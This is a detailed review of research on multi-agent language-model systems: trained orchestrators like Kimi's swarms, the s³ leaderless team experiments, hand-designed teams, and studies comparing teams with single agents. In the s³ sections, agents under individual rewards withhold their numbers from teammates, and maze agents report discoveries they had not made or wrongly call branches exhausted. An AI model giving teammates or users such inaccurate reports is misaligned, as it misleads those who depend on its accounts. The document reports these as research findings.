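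The evidence for speed is stronger. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given level of quality in a third of the single agent's time, falling to less than a quarter as the required quality rose. But neither the speed figures nor the scores compare the two at equal token use. A swarm can use far more tokens than one agent, so a fair baseline would give the single agent as many attempts as the same number of tokens allows. Pan and colleagues made that comparison for Countdown, but it is still missing for the swarm.

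### Larger windows and larger swarms

K2.6 can run up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, up from 100 and 1,500. Claw Groups, a trial feature, also lets its orchestrator assign work to people and to other developers' agents, and reassign a task when one of them stalls. The single agent has also improved. On WideSearch, one K2.6 agent, using a harness that kept only the latest tool results once the context filled up, scored 80.8%, slightly above K2.5's swarm.

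Its successor, K3, has a window of a million tokens. According to IntuitionLabs, the K3 report gives a BrowseComp score of 90.4% with the full window and no context management, higher than the score of K2.6's swarm. (Moonshot's launch chart has 91.2%, but Agentpedia notes that this comes from a different setting.) K3 is a newer model with other improvements, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the window. But when a task fits in one context, overflow is no longer a reason to divide it, and the remaining reasons are speed and keeping errors apart. In October 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the latest model in the series, which also has a million-token window.

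Running more sub-agents at once does not always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests different models as orchestrators and measures the average number of sub-agents running at a time and the time saved compared with running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Unnecessary waiting and repeated work can cancel out the time gained by running more sub-agents in parallel. Kimi K2.5 may be prone to this because, early in its training, it earned a bonus just for starting sub-agents, though the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

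### What training learned and what people supplied

Moonshot AI's page on the K2.6 swarm, *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, describes its organisation as "designed by AI, not humans". That is accurate for the list of sub-agents in a particular run, which no person wrote. But the training involved a good deal of human design, as it did for the other systems.

| System | Operations supplied | First examples supplied | Reward and tasks supplied | What training determined |
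|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Spawn and join | 500,000 traces from a search program, including the choice of branches | Correct answers on Countdown | Mainly how many children to start |
| Zheng and colleagues | Markers for parallel paths and a summary | Solutions to about 7,000 easy problems, prompted from a stronger model | Correct answers, with a reward for parallel blocks in some stages; easy, then hard mathematics | How often to branch, and at what point in a solution |
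| Lian and colleagues | An outline and one level of threads | 959 traces rewritten by GPT-5, then 17,491 of the model's own | Correct answers plus a capped speed bonus; mathematics | Which parts of a solution to run side by side |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Tools for creating a sub-agent and assigning it a task | General training in tool use; no delegation examples described | Final result, two temporary bonuses and a limit on critical steps; tasks that favour parallel work | How many sub-agents to start, when, and with what roles and instructions |

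People supplied all of these models with the operation of opening another context, much as Kobayashi and colleagues supplied the metacontroller. The Kimi orchestrator had the most freedom to choose what to put in the new contexts. It may have needed no special examples because starting a sub-agent is another tool call, and it had already learned to use tools in its general training.

The choices left to the model are also the least well measured. Pan and colleagues isolated what reinforcement learning had contributed by fixing the number of children and running the model again. There is no comparable test of whether the Kimi orchestrator's subtasks are better than the ones it would have written before training. Giving the trained and untrained orchestrators the same number of sub-agents would help, as would measuring how often each delegates when a task can't be usefully divided and the step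 limit allows it to work alone. *ThreadWeaver* offers a little evidence that a trained model divides work differently depending on the problem. Its speedup was close to nothing on AIME 2025 and largest on a test where many problems contain independent calculations. But a model that divided every problem in the same way might show much the same pattern, because some problems gain more from being divided.

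*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 papers and systems. Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also use several agents, but public documents don't disclose whether reinforcement learning taught the models to coordinate them. Zhang separates orchestration into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which agent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop.

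## How roles arise among agents trained with a shared reward

The Kimi orchestrator chose what its sub-agents would do, but people had already decided that one agent would be in charge. Jha and colleagues' method, s³, instead trains several copies of one model as a team without designating a leader, assigning roles or fixing the order of speaking. The agents' way of working together came mostly from the reward on one of the two tasks tested, and mostly from examples generated by a program that people had written on the other.

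### How the team works

Each agent has its own context and its own copy of the task, and it can't see its teammates' reasoning or tool results. One tool sends a message to a single teammate or to everyone, and another lets an agent read the messages it has received. Agents decide whether to use either tool. When a message arrives, the harness shows the recipient a notice with the sender's name, but the agent has to call the reading tool to see the text. An agent that stops calling tools goes idle until the next message arrives.

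All the agents work at the same time. The harness generates their text in pieces of at most 1,024 tokens and inserts notices between pieces, so a message can interrupt an agent in the middle of a long thought. In each episode the agents get new names, drawn at random from agent_1 to agent_64, so training can't just make agent_1 the leader.

The prompt allows agents to work alone, but some of its advice about messages is close to an instruction to divide the work. In the search task, for example, Jha and colleagues told the agents to "tell partners which part you are investigating so they can avoid duplicating it".

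### One reward for everyone

Let S be 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. Every agent then receives the same reward:

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\tau_i|}{NL}\right)\right)$$

Here |τ_i| is the number of tokens that agent i generated, N is the number of agents and L is each agent's token allowance, so the fraction is the share of its total allowance that the team used. A team that succeeds earns 0.875 if it uses half its allowance and 0.75 if it uses all of it. A team that fails earns 0 regardless of how many tokens it used. If the reward also penalized failed teams for using tokens, agents could reduce their penalty on a hard problem by giving up early.

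The reward depends on the team's best answer. Jha and colleagues argue that a reward based on the average would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then debate until they reach a consensus. A reward based on the sum would favor large teams just because they are large.

In training, eight teams attempt each problem. A team's score is its reward minus the mean reward of the eight, divided by the standard deviation of their rewards. DeepSeek's method scores single attempts in the same way. Every token that any member wrote gets the team's score, so this training has the same credit problem that led Moonshot to freeze its sub-agents. Jha and colleagues do not try to measure each agent's contribution and rely instead on comparisons between many teams.

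Once nearly all teams succeed, the division also magnifies small differences in token use, as it did with Lian and colleagues' speed bonus. This doesn't seem to have hurt accuracy in s³, and it probably helps explain why the agents' exchanges became so short.

### Pooling private numbers

In the simpler task, each of four agents gets a whole number from 1 to 99, written in English, such as "seventy-three". The team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. To do this, each agent has to send its own number, read the others' numbers, keep track of who sent what and avoid answering too early.

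Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for 200 updates with no examples to imitate, and its success on new problems rose from 1.6% to 93%. In two comparison runs with the same number of attempts, success reached 35% when the model imitated its own successful teams and only 13% when each agent's reward depended on its own list being right.

In about half of the early teams, at least one agent never sent its number, and in most of the others the agents exchanged direct messages. The agents then switched to broadcasting to everyone, at first repeating themselves. By the end, every agent broadcast exactly once in about 80% of the teams. Training with individual rewards took the same starting behaviour in the opposite direction:

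| Measure | Start of training | End, team reward | End, individual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that read messages before sending their number | 20% | 0.4% | 48% |
| Messages sent on the sender's first turn | 50% | 95% | 28% |
| Inequality in how much the agents send (0 means equal) | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Failed teams in which an agent never sent a message | 53% | 13% | 74% |

(The end figures in the last row cover the second half of training.)

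The team reward favored broadcasting from early on. In the first half of training, teams whose members each broadcast once succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that conversed through direct messages, when both used the same version of the model on the same problem. Agents also learned to send messages before thinking at length. Their median opening thought shrank from at least 700 words to 65, and their teams' token use fell from about a third of their allowance to about 3%.

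Imitating successful teams didn't produce this convention. This method copies everything a successful team did, including redundant messages, and doesn't use the teams that failed, so it doesn't discourage a habit that usually fails but occasionally works. At the start, only about 3% of teams succeeded, so each update had around 8 of 256 teams to imitate.

Part of the convention came from the prompt, which includes this example broadcast: "My private number is forty-two (42). Please share your own assignment." The example's second sentence still appears in 23% of late messages. When agents misstate their own number, they say forty-two about 25% of the time, and the next most common mistake accounts for 4%. The agents therefore took the broadcast from the prompt, and training determined that everyone should send one, only once, and before reading anything.

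This is a convention, but it's debatable whether it includes any roles. The inequality in the table fell almost to zero, so all four agents ended up doing the same thing. A team with one collector would need only three messages, one from each of the other agents, and the agents could have chosen the collector without talking, for instance by picking the agent with the lowest number in its name. Either training never reached that arrangement or the arrangement worked less well. When every agent collects the numbers, the team has four chances to submit a correct list, which matters because most of the late failures came from agents that had received every number and then copied one wrongly.

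### Why individually rewarded agents fall silent

An agent that sends its number helps only its teammates, since it already knows the number. If its reward depends on its own answer, it has no reason to send it. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, in which everyone would do better if everyone contributed, but each player does better by letting the others contribute. Late in training with individual rewards, agents that never sent anything were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did. Teams with a silent member succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than other teams on the same problem.

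The first of those comparisons partly follows from how the task is set up. If one agent withholds its number, no teammate can know the full list, so only the silent agent can be right without guessing. The training method probably makes things worse, because it scores each agent against all 32 agents attempting the same problem, including its three teammates. An agent that helps its teammates raises the average it is scored against. The control is therefore slightly competitive as well as selfish, and a version that compared agents only across teams might have performed better.

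The agents' reasoning gives little sign that they were freeloading on purpose. Silent agents mentioned reward or credit in about 1% of their turns and planned to send their number in 47%. Many seem to have been distracted. Late in training, 54% of agents interrupted by a teammate's notice during their first turn never sent a message, compared with 16% of the others. An interrupted agent would read the message and then spend its remaining turns on its inbox. Under the team reward, agents learned to send so quickly that no notice could arrive first.

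### Adding more agents

Pooling gets harder as teams grow, because one missing number is enough to spoil the list. Jha and colleagues express this as a bound. Suppose each transfer of a number to a given recipient works with probability q, independently of the others. The recipient needs N − 1 transfers to work, and any of the N agents could be the one that succeeds, so

$$P(\text{success}) \le \min\left(1,\ N q^{N-1}\right)$$

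With q at 0.7, each agent in a team of four has a 34% chance (0.7³) of having all the numbers. Multiplying by four gives 1.37, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the team's performance. In a team of sixteen, each agent needs fifteen successful transfers, which happen with probability 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.5%. Multiplying by sixteen gives a bound of 7.6%, which the team can't exceed unless its transfers become more reliable.

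The researchers tested the trained model in larger teams without training it further. It succeeded about 55% of the time with eight agents and about 18% with twelve, while both comparison models almost never succeeded. With sixteen agents, it struggled too. Success declines as teams grow, as the bound suggests, but more steeply than it would with a fixed q. If recipients succeed or fail independently, a success rate of 93% with four agents implies a q of roughly 0.79. With the same q, twelve agents should succeed about 60% of the time.

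So reliability must itself have fallen as the team grew, as we would expect. When each of sixteen agents broadcasts once, the harness makes 240 deliveries, compared with 12 in a team of four, and every agent has to keep track of fifteen senders. There are 32,768 possible combinations of teammates who have already reported, compared with 8 in a team of four. An agent can handle this only if it has learned a general rule, such as waiting until every teammate on its list has reported. A model trained only in teams of four could instead learn to wait for three reports.

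### Searching a tree of rooms

The other task doesn't require any communication, so a team has to beat best-of-N. Each agent explores its own copy of a maze shaped like a tree. Every junction has three doors leading onwards, junctions are ten moves apart, and the exit is one of 27 dead ends. The shortest route takes 30 moves. Searching the whole maze can take 780, more than an agent can usually make with 8,192 tokens. The team succeeds as soon as one agent reaches the exit.

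All the agents see the doors in the same order, so copies of one model tend to start down the same branch. Giving each agent its own random order would have spread them out, but Jha and colleagues chose not to because they wanted the agents to learn to do this themselves. A developer who only wanted to solve mazes could randomize the order in the harness instead of training the agents to spread out.

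Before reinforcement learning, most versions of the model (Qwen3-1.7B) imitated a scripted program searching smaller mazes. The table gives success rates with four agents.

| Condition | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward, without messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Agents trained alone, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |
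| Team reward, with messages, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Agents trained alone, no demonstrations, best of four | 12.0% | 15.1% |

Removing messages lowers the success rate by 19 percentage points, and the agents visit many more of the same rooms. However, the version without messages is a weak baseline, because it started from a model that had imitated agents with messages and it tends to take the first door. Its success rate was far lower when the exit lay behind the third door. Agents trained alone had imitated a program that searched without messages, and they divided their first moves almost evenly among the three doors just by sampling at random.

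The team's advantage over those agents was 9.4 points with four agents, but this was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the advantage was 7.3 points and remained significant. It was close to zero with eight and slightly negative with twelve, because that many independent searchers nearly always find the exit anyway. Messages therefore let a somewhat smaller team perform as well as a larger one.

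The researchers ran training once per condition and tested each trained model six times. The repeated tests measure how much results vary between tests of the same model, but not between training runs. Differences of a few points in the maze could therefore come from chance variation in training, though a gap as large as 93% against 13% probably doesn't.

### Who taught the agents to claim branches

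The trained teams divide the search. Each agent announces a branch before taking it and reports it as exhausted after searching it. Both kinds of message come from the demonstrations, in which four scripted explorers announced their branches, preferred ones nobody had claimed, and backed out of branches a teammate had reported empty. Reinforcement learning hardly changed these messages. The agents kept the script's wording, and the share of claims that duplicated a teammate's stayed at 16–17%.

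The success rates fit this. After imitation alone, teams with messages were already 15 points ahead of teams without them, and reinforcement learning on harder mazes added only about four more.

Without demonstrations, the agents didn't learn to claim branches, even though the prompt suggested it. They took the first door on 99.9% of their first moves and solved 0.3% of the mazes whose exit was behind the third door. They did learn to send more messages, and by the end they sent them about as often as the agents that had seen demonstrations. Their early messages often reported discoveries they hadn't made, and the later ones asked for help, with lines such as "Let's work together to find the exit." Teams that sent more messages did not succeed noticeably more often.

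Even after the demonstrations, the opening split is no better than chance. All four agents announce a branch before reading anyone else's announcement, and 40% of these first claims duplicate a teammate's. Random choices among three doors would also give 40%, since four agents would cover 2.4 different doors on average and the other 1.6 claims would be duplicates. Perfect coordination would give 25%, because four agents share three doors. Agents that have read a teammate's claim at a junction choose a different door 58% of the time, below the 67% that a random choice among three doors would give. The 67% baseline is rough, because agents may already have searched some of the doors. Still, the claims seem to do less to keep agents apart at the start than the messages themselves would suggest, and later reports of exhausted branches may help more.

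Those reports can also be wrong. They were always true when the sender had visited every room in the branch. When the sender had seen half of the branch or less, the exit was in the branch it had reported exhausted 13% of the time. In 32% of the failed teams, at least one agent had read a false report about the branch with the exit.

Individual rewards worked as well as the team reward in the maze. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit itself, so reports from teammates help it earn its own reward. This explains why agents would read messages but not why they would send them, since only the first agent out of the maze earns a reward and reporting an empty branch helps its rivals. A likelier explanation is that the agents had already learned to send reports from the demonstrations, and 200 updates were too few to unlearn it. In the number task, where the agents had not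 already learned to send reports, they learned not to communicate when trained with individual rewards.

### Training with roles already assigned

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning on teams whose structure was designed by people. *Stronger Together* (2025) adapts DeepSeek's comparison method to such teams by grouping attempts by agent and by turn. This suits a team with fixed jobs, because a planner's first message and a coder's third are attempts at different things. The agents can share one set of weights or have a separate set for each role. With Qwen3-1.7B, a team trained this way scored 5 percentage points higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, than a single agent trained with the ordinary method.

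Jha and colleagues describe Avalon-M1, a much larger system, as the closest to theirs. It combines a collective reward with a built-in leader, a "chief executive" agent that hires up to eight specialists and writes their roles. The reward also penalises the leader for hiring fewer agents than its budget allows, much as Moonshot's temporary bonus favoured starting sub-agents. A single agent given the same number of tokens recovers about three fifths of the gain. The s³ experiments include no version with a built-in leader, so they don't show whether a team learns a better organisation without one.

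### Training among other agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has trained far larger models among other agents, but it has published much less about how. In his 2025 interview with Latent Space, Noam Brown called the AIs of the day cavemen because they worked in isolation and had no civilisation to build on. He has since described multi-agent behaviour as "a very difficult thing to train". Understanding AI reports that he told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning and they seemed to prefer working by themselves.

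The interrupted agents in the number task had a similar problem. Under the team reward, a very small model learned to avoid it in 200 updates, but only by acting before it could be interrupted. That strategy wouldn't help an agent that needs to think for hours while messages keep arriving.

Brown also said it was striking to watch the agents begin to talk to each other during training, which suggests that training at least made communication more frequent. He attributes the later success mainly to the models becoming more general and more powerful. OpenAI has released no comparison between a model trained among other agents and an equally capable one trained alone, so we can't tell how much of the success came from training with other agents and how much from more capable models.

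Understanding AI describes an unprompted division of work, and Pathways AI reports that leaders also emerged among OpenAI's agents, largely based on which agents had found and shared useful information. If that account is right, these agents came closer to forming roles than the s³ teams did, because the leaders did something the other agents did not.

Roles that agents create for themselves don't necessarily help them. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an experiment in which 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a civilisation in the game. The colony never thrived, and at one point four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to apply one piece of bone meal to one block of wheat.

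## How learned decomposition compares with hand-designed teams

A developer could have written a role as pointless as the sole fertilizer operator's, and a hand-designed team would have kept it for every task. A trained model can at least drop a role that doesn't help. Researchers have rarely compared learned and hand-designed teams directly, so it is hard to tell whether this freedom makes learned teams better. Most of the evidence comes from comparing hand-designed teams with a single agent, which may or may not divide the work within its own chain of thought.

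### What each approach fixes in advance

Two designs from 2023 set the pattern for hand-built teams. MetaGPT gives its agents job titles from software engineering and has them pass structured documents along a pipeline. In multi-agent debate, copies of a model answer the same question and argue about it in ordinary prose over several rounds. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested a short version of debate in which two debaters answer separately and criticise each other, and then an aggregator gives the final answer.

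*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) argues that neither design separates a proposal from a challenge or preserves dissent. Prakash's system, DCI, prescribes far more, including 14 labelled kinds of move such as "propose", "challenge" and "bridge". Anthropic's Claude Research system, deployed in 2025, prescribes less, because its lead agent splits the question into parts at run time.

The table compares two designed teams with the trained Kimi K2.5 swarm and the leaderless s³ teams.

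| | Debate (short version) | DCI | Kimi K2.5 swarm | s³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Two debaters, one aggregator | Framer, Explorer, Challenger, Integrator | One orchestrator, which names the rest | None |
| Order | Answer, criticise, combine | Five phases | Orchestrator decides | Agents decide |
| Messages | Free text | 14 labelled moves | One report per sub-agent | Free text, to one or all |
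| What an agent sees | The question and the other's answer | A shared workspace, after a private first proposal | Its own instructions and task | Its own task and the messages it reads |
| When to stop | After the critiques | On convergence or at a round limit | Orchestrator decides, within a step limit | Agents decide, within a token allowance |

Even in the two trained systems, people decided which agents can write to which others and what information a new agent receives. In *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026), an orchestrator chooses among three fixed actions: start a new solution, compare existing ones, or accept an answer and have it checked. This raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by 4.7 to 18.0 points over one direct call to the model, but the extra computation could explain much of the gain.

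A learned orchestrator may also reinvent a familiar design. *DynaFlow* (2026) classifies model-written workflow programs by whether their agents work in series or in parallel, and whether the agents have complementary roles or the same role. By that scheme, the Planner, Critic, Refiner and Solver form a serial team with complementary roles, and the s³ agents that pool their numbers all have the same role.

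### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, both alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work without communicating, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, agents in a decentralised team debate as equals, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and debate between agents. Across six sets of tasks, they tested 260 configurations instead of the full 270 because Anthropic had withdrawn one model before the last two sets. The table gives average success rates, some calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

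| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
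| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |

The paper's headline figures are relative changes. The +80.8% in financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the −70.0% in planning is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all six sets of tasks was −0.3%.

The traces suggest why the results for finance and planning differed so much. In finance, one sub-agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do these in turn and covered less. In the Minecraft planning task, a single agent crafted a diorite wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move six blocks into the grid, and craft. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

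These teams had to divide every task, but a trained orchestrator could have done the diorite wall task alone. The planning results are therefore stronger evidence against forcing agents to split up work than against letting them delegate.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to the 260 results, in which the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the single agent gets better:

$$\text{benefit of more agents} \propto 0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

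P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the regression predicts that more agents reduce performance.

The threshold is a rule of thumb at best. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and the evidence for the 0.236 estimate is only suggestive after correcting for the number of effects tested. The table also contains exceptions. Decentralised teams gained on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams lost on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

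The regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it leaves most of the variation unexplained. A version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full version correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six sets of tasks as the data used to fit it.

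The paper reports error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. The larger figure estimates, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused. People often misread these figures as ratios of failure rates, but independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. In the regression, neither error amplification (p = 0.66) nor its interaction with the number of tools had a significant effect. The independent teams were also at a disadvantage because their aggregator could not vote or compare answers. The same agents would have scored higher under best-of-N.

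It is also unclear how closely the researchers matched the budgets. They say in one place that they matched the maximum number of iterations, and in another that they matched the total reasoning tokens. Yet they report almost the same success rates for single agents and centralised teams (46.6% and 46.3%), but 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for the teams. That implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' losses in planning look even worse, and their gains in finance are less impressive.

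### One agent with the whole budget

Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's own account of its research system as attributing much of the advantage of teams to extra computation. They therefore gave one agent and five designs of team the same limit on thinking tokens, and they offer a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context and M a message that some agent writes from C. Then

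$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A message can leave out something relevant in the context but cannot add anything about the answer that the context lacks. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context and that the team has no other source of information.

The models answered questions that require several linked facts, such as a person's employer's home city, without any tools. These are average accuracies over four models and two sets of questions:

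| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Planner and sequential workers | Specialised roles in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, the models hardly reason. At every higher limit, the single agent was the best or statistically tied for best. It also tended to stop well short of the limit. With 1,000 tokens allowed, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone used about half as many as the sequential team. By 10,000 tokens, debate and parallel roles had almost caught up with the single agent, but the planner with sequential workers, the closest of the five to a MetaGPT-style pipeline, had not.

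The sequential team clearly beat the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones. With 30% replaced, the single agent was still ahead. Few users will have a context as badly damaged as the 70% case. Adding irrelevant sentences is a more realistic kind of damage, and the single agent stayed ahead in that test too.

A designed team follows a supplied sequence of steps, or workflow, and gives each step a separate context. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) keeps the workflow but removes the separate contexts by having one model, usually GPT-4o mini, play every role in a single conversation. Search programs produced the workflows by using another model to propose and revise them. With workflows from the best program, the single conversation matched separate agents or beat them by up to 0.7 points on all six main tests. It scored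 up to 3.7 points lower than separate agents on four of the six when the workflows came from an older program.

Supplying the steps helped much more than giving each role a separate context. On one programming test, GPT-4o mini scored 73.3% with an ordinary chain of thought and about 81% with the best workflow, whether or not the roles had separate contexts. But GPT-4o mini is a 2024 model without reasoning training, which is the kind of model that supplied steps should help most.

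The single conversation was also cheaper, by up to 63% on one test, because the model did not have to reprocess text that the roles share. The researchers calculated those savings for an ideal cache. They found little difference in measured running times on Qwen3-8B, an open model.

### Where communication beats a bigger budget

The best evidence for teams comes from tasks in which agents find things out as they work. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave identical agents a shared directory but no assigned roles or orchestrator. The agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player must discover. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams of five solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team would take 33 independent agents and about five times as many tokens.

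The teams succeeded in only four of the 25 games. In one of them, LP85, none of 64 single agents succeeded, but teams of five did so 65% of the time.

The researchers then gave the single agent and the team equal action budgets on LP85 and another game where communication had helped. A single agent with the whole team's allowance of actions peaked at 10% on LP85 and never solved the other game, which the team solved 15% of the time. When five agents had to share one agent's usual allowance, they did worse than the single agent. Each agent apparently needs enough actions to discover something before sharing can help.

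In a second task, agents wrote programs to pack irregular pieces into a small rectangle. The best of 60 solo runs scored 0.883 and the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, for the same total number of agent-hours. Judging by the winning team's log, it scored higher because its agents built on one another's ideas. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its version was slow and hardly raised the score. A second agent read the message, rebuilt the idea without looking at the code and made it fast enough to test every orientation. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls.

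Tran and Kiela's inequality doesn't rule this out. In their experiment, the question contained all the information the agents received, so a message could only lose information. In a game or a packing problem, each agent's experiments produce information that no other agent has, and agents can use the score to judge whether an idea is worth copying. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where feedback may not rank unfinished solutions reliably, two communicating agents did no better than two independent attempts.

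Park and colleagues still designed the rules for sharing by hand, though the agents worked out who did what. Each agent had to claim an approach that differed from those already taken. It could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it had to keep one variation of its own.

### Training a designed team into one model

Developers can also train a single model to imitate a designed team that works. *Chain-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) converts recorded runs of existing multi-agent systems into training examples for one model, then applies reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The trained model switches between tool-using and role-playing agents as it works, and it set records on tests of web research and coding.

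Here the structure still appears as text, but largely because the training examples contain it. The same examples also teach the model to use tools and carry out long tasks, so the high scores don't show that the roles matter. Training a second copy on the same runs with the role labels removed would help separate the effect of the roles from the effect of learning those skills. The labels might fade if training rewards only the answer, since most of the parallel blocks did in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

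*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) compiles a team of agents into one agent with a list of skills. Each skill has a description, which the model uses to select it, and a prompt or tool that carries it out. The list preserves the team's division of labour without requiring handoffs between agents.

*One Model, Many Minds* (2026) removes the conversation between roles entirely. It learns a set of steering vectors, one for each candidate specialisation, and blends them into a single vector for each question. The model then answers in one turn. This beat other single-agent methods and was more efficient than a team. As with the ban on "wait" and similar words, the benefit did not depend on a visible exchange. The method keeps little of the team besides its accuracy, since a reader could not recover the roles from the text.

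### Better orchestrators and larger teams

A team's performance also depends on which model leads it. *SwarmBench* has ten models lead sub-agents from the same pool on 400 tasks of eight kinds. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5, and the weakest, Qwen3-30B, averaged 25.2. A language model grader rated the lead models lower at combining results than at dividing the task or assigning the parts.

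The benchmark cannot test whether a model delegates only when delegation helps, because the orchestrator may not use tools or answer by itself, and the harness hides part of the task from it. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model tested both as an orchestrator and alone. It scored 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, but the budgets were not equal. On downloading batches of files, Haiku did better alone, scoring 40.1 against 34.3.

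Adding agents brings diminishing returns. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes this with a formula that economists use for human teams. If n agents work on a task, the speedup is roughly

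$$\text{speedup} = n^{\lambda}$$

where λ is 1 if the work divides perfectly and lower if the workers get in each other's way. Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to estimates for people. At 0.6, ten agents finish about four times as fast as one and do 2.5 times as much work in total. A hundred finish about 16 times as fast and do more than six times the work.

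In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Noam Brown has said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and that teamwork deserves less than 10% of the credit. OpenAI has not compared the two team sizes because of the cost. If Ord's range held at that scale, a team a tenth the size would take three to five times as long. Park and colleagues' teams solved a game that single agents never did, so the benefit went beyond speed. However, their largest team on the games had five members.

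### The bitter lesson and the case for design

Reliability is the best reason to design a team by hand. Every session of Prakash's DCI system ended with a complete record of the decision, and 98% included a minority report. On tasks where each agent held part of the information, DCI scored 9.56, the highest score of any system on any type of task. A learned orchestrator can't guarantee this reliability, because training may remove a check that rarely affects the reward.

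Fixed roles and labelled messages also make a team easier to inspect. An auditor can look up who challenged a proposal and what happened to the objection. But the record contains only what the agents wrote, so as evidence it has the same limits as any reasoning trace. If the protocol requires a minority report every time, the agents will write one even when none of them had a serious objection.

Cost is a weaker argument for designing teams by hand. DCI used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent, whose answers scored 0.60 points higher overall. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of its research system, which reports a 15-fold increase in token use. Hand design is still more accessible, because anyone can write a planner prompt and few organisations can train a trillion-parameter orchestrator. Fixed roles can also save money when a cheap model does the routine work, as in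 Jiang and colleagues' system.

According to Sutton's bitter lesson, built-in structure helps a system at first and later holds it back. The evidence on hand-written roles mostly fits this pattern. Giving GPT-4o mini the steps to follow helped it, but designed teams gave the reasoning models in Tran and Kiela's experiments little or no advantage once those models could reason at enough length. Rules about roles also don't transfer well. Jiang and colleagues got the best results with the stronger model as planner, while Kim and colleagues found that in web research, strong sub-agents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. A better model can also outperform a team of older ones. Five cooperating copies of Sonnet 4.6 solved 8% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on these games.

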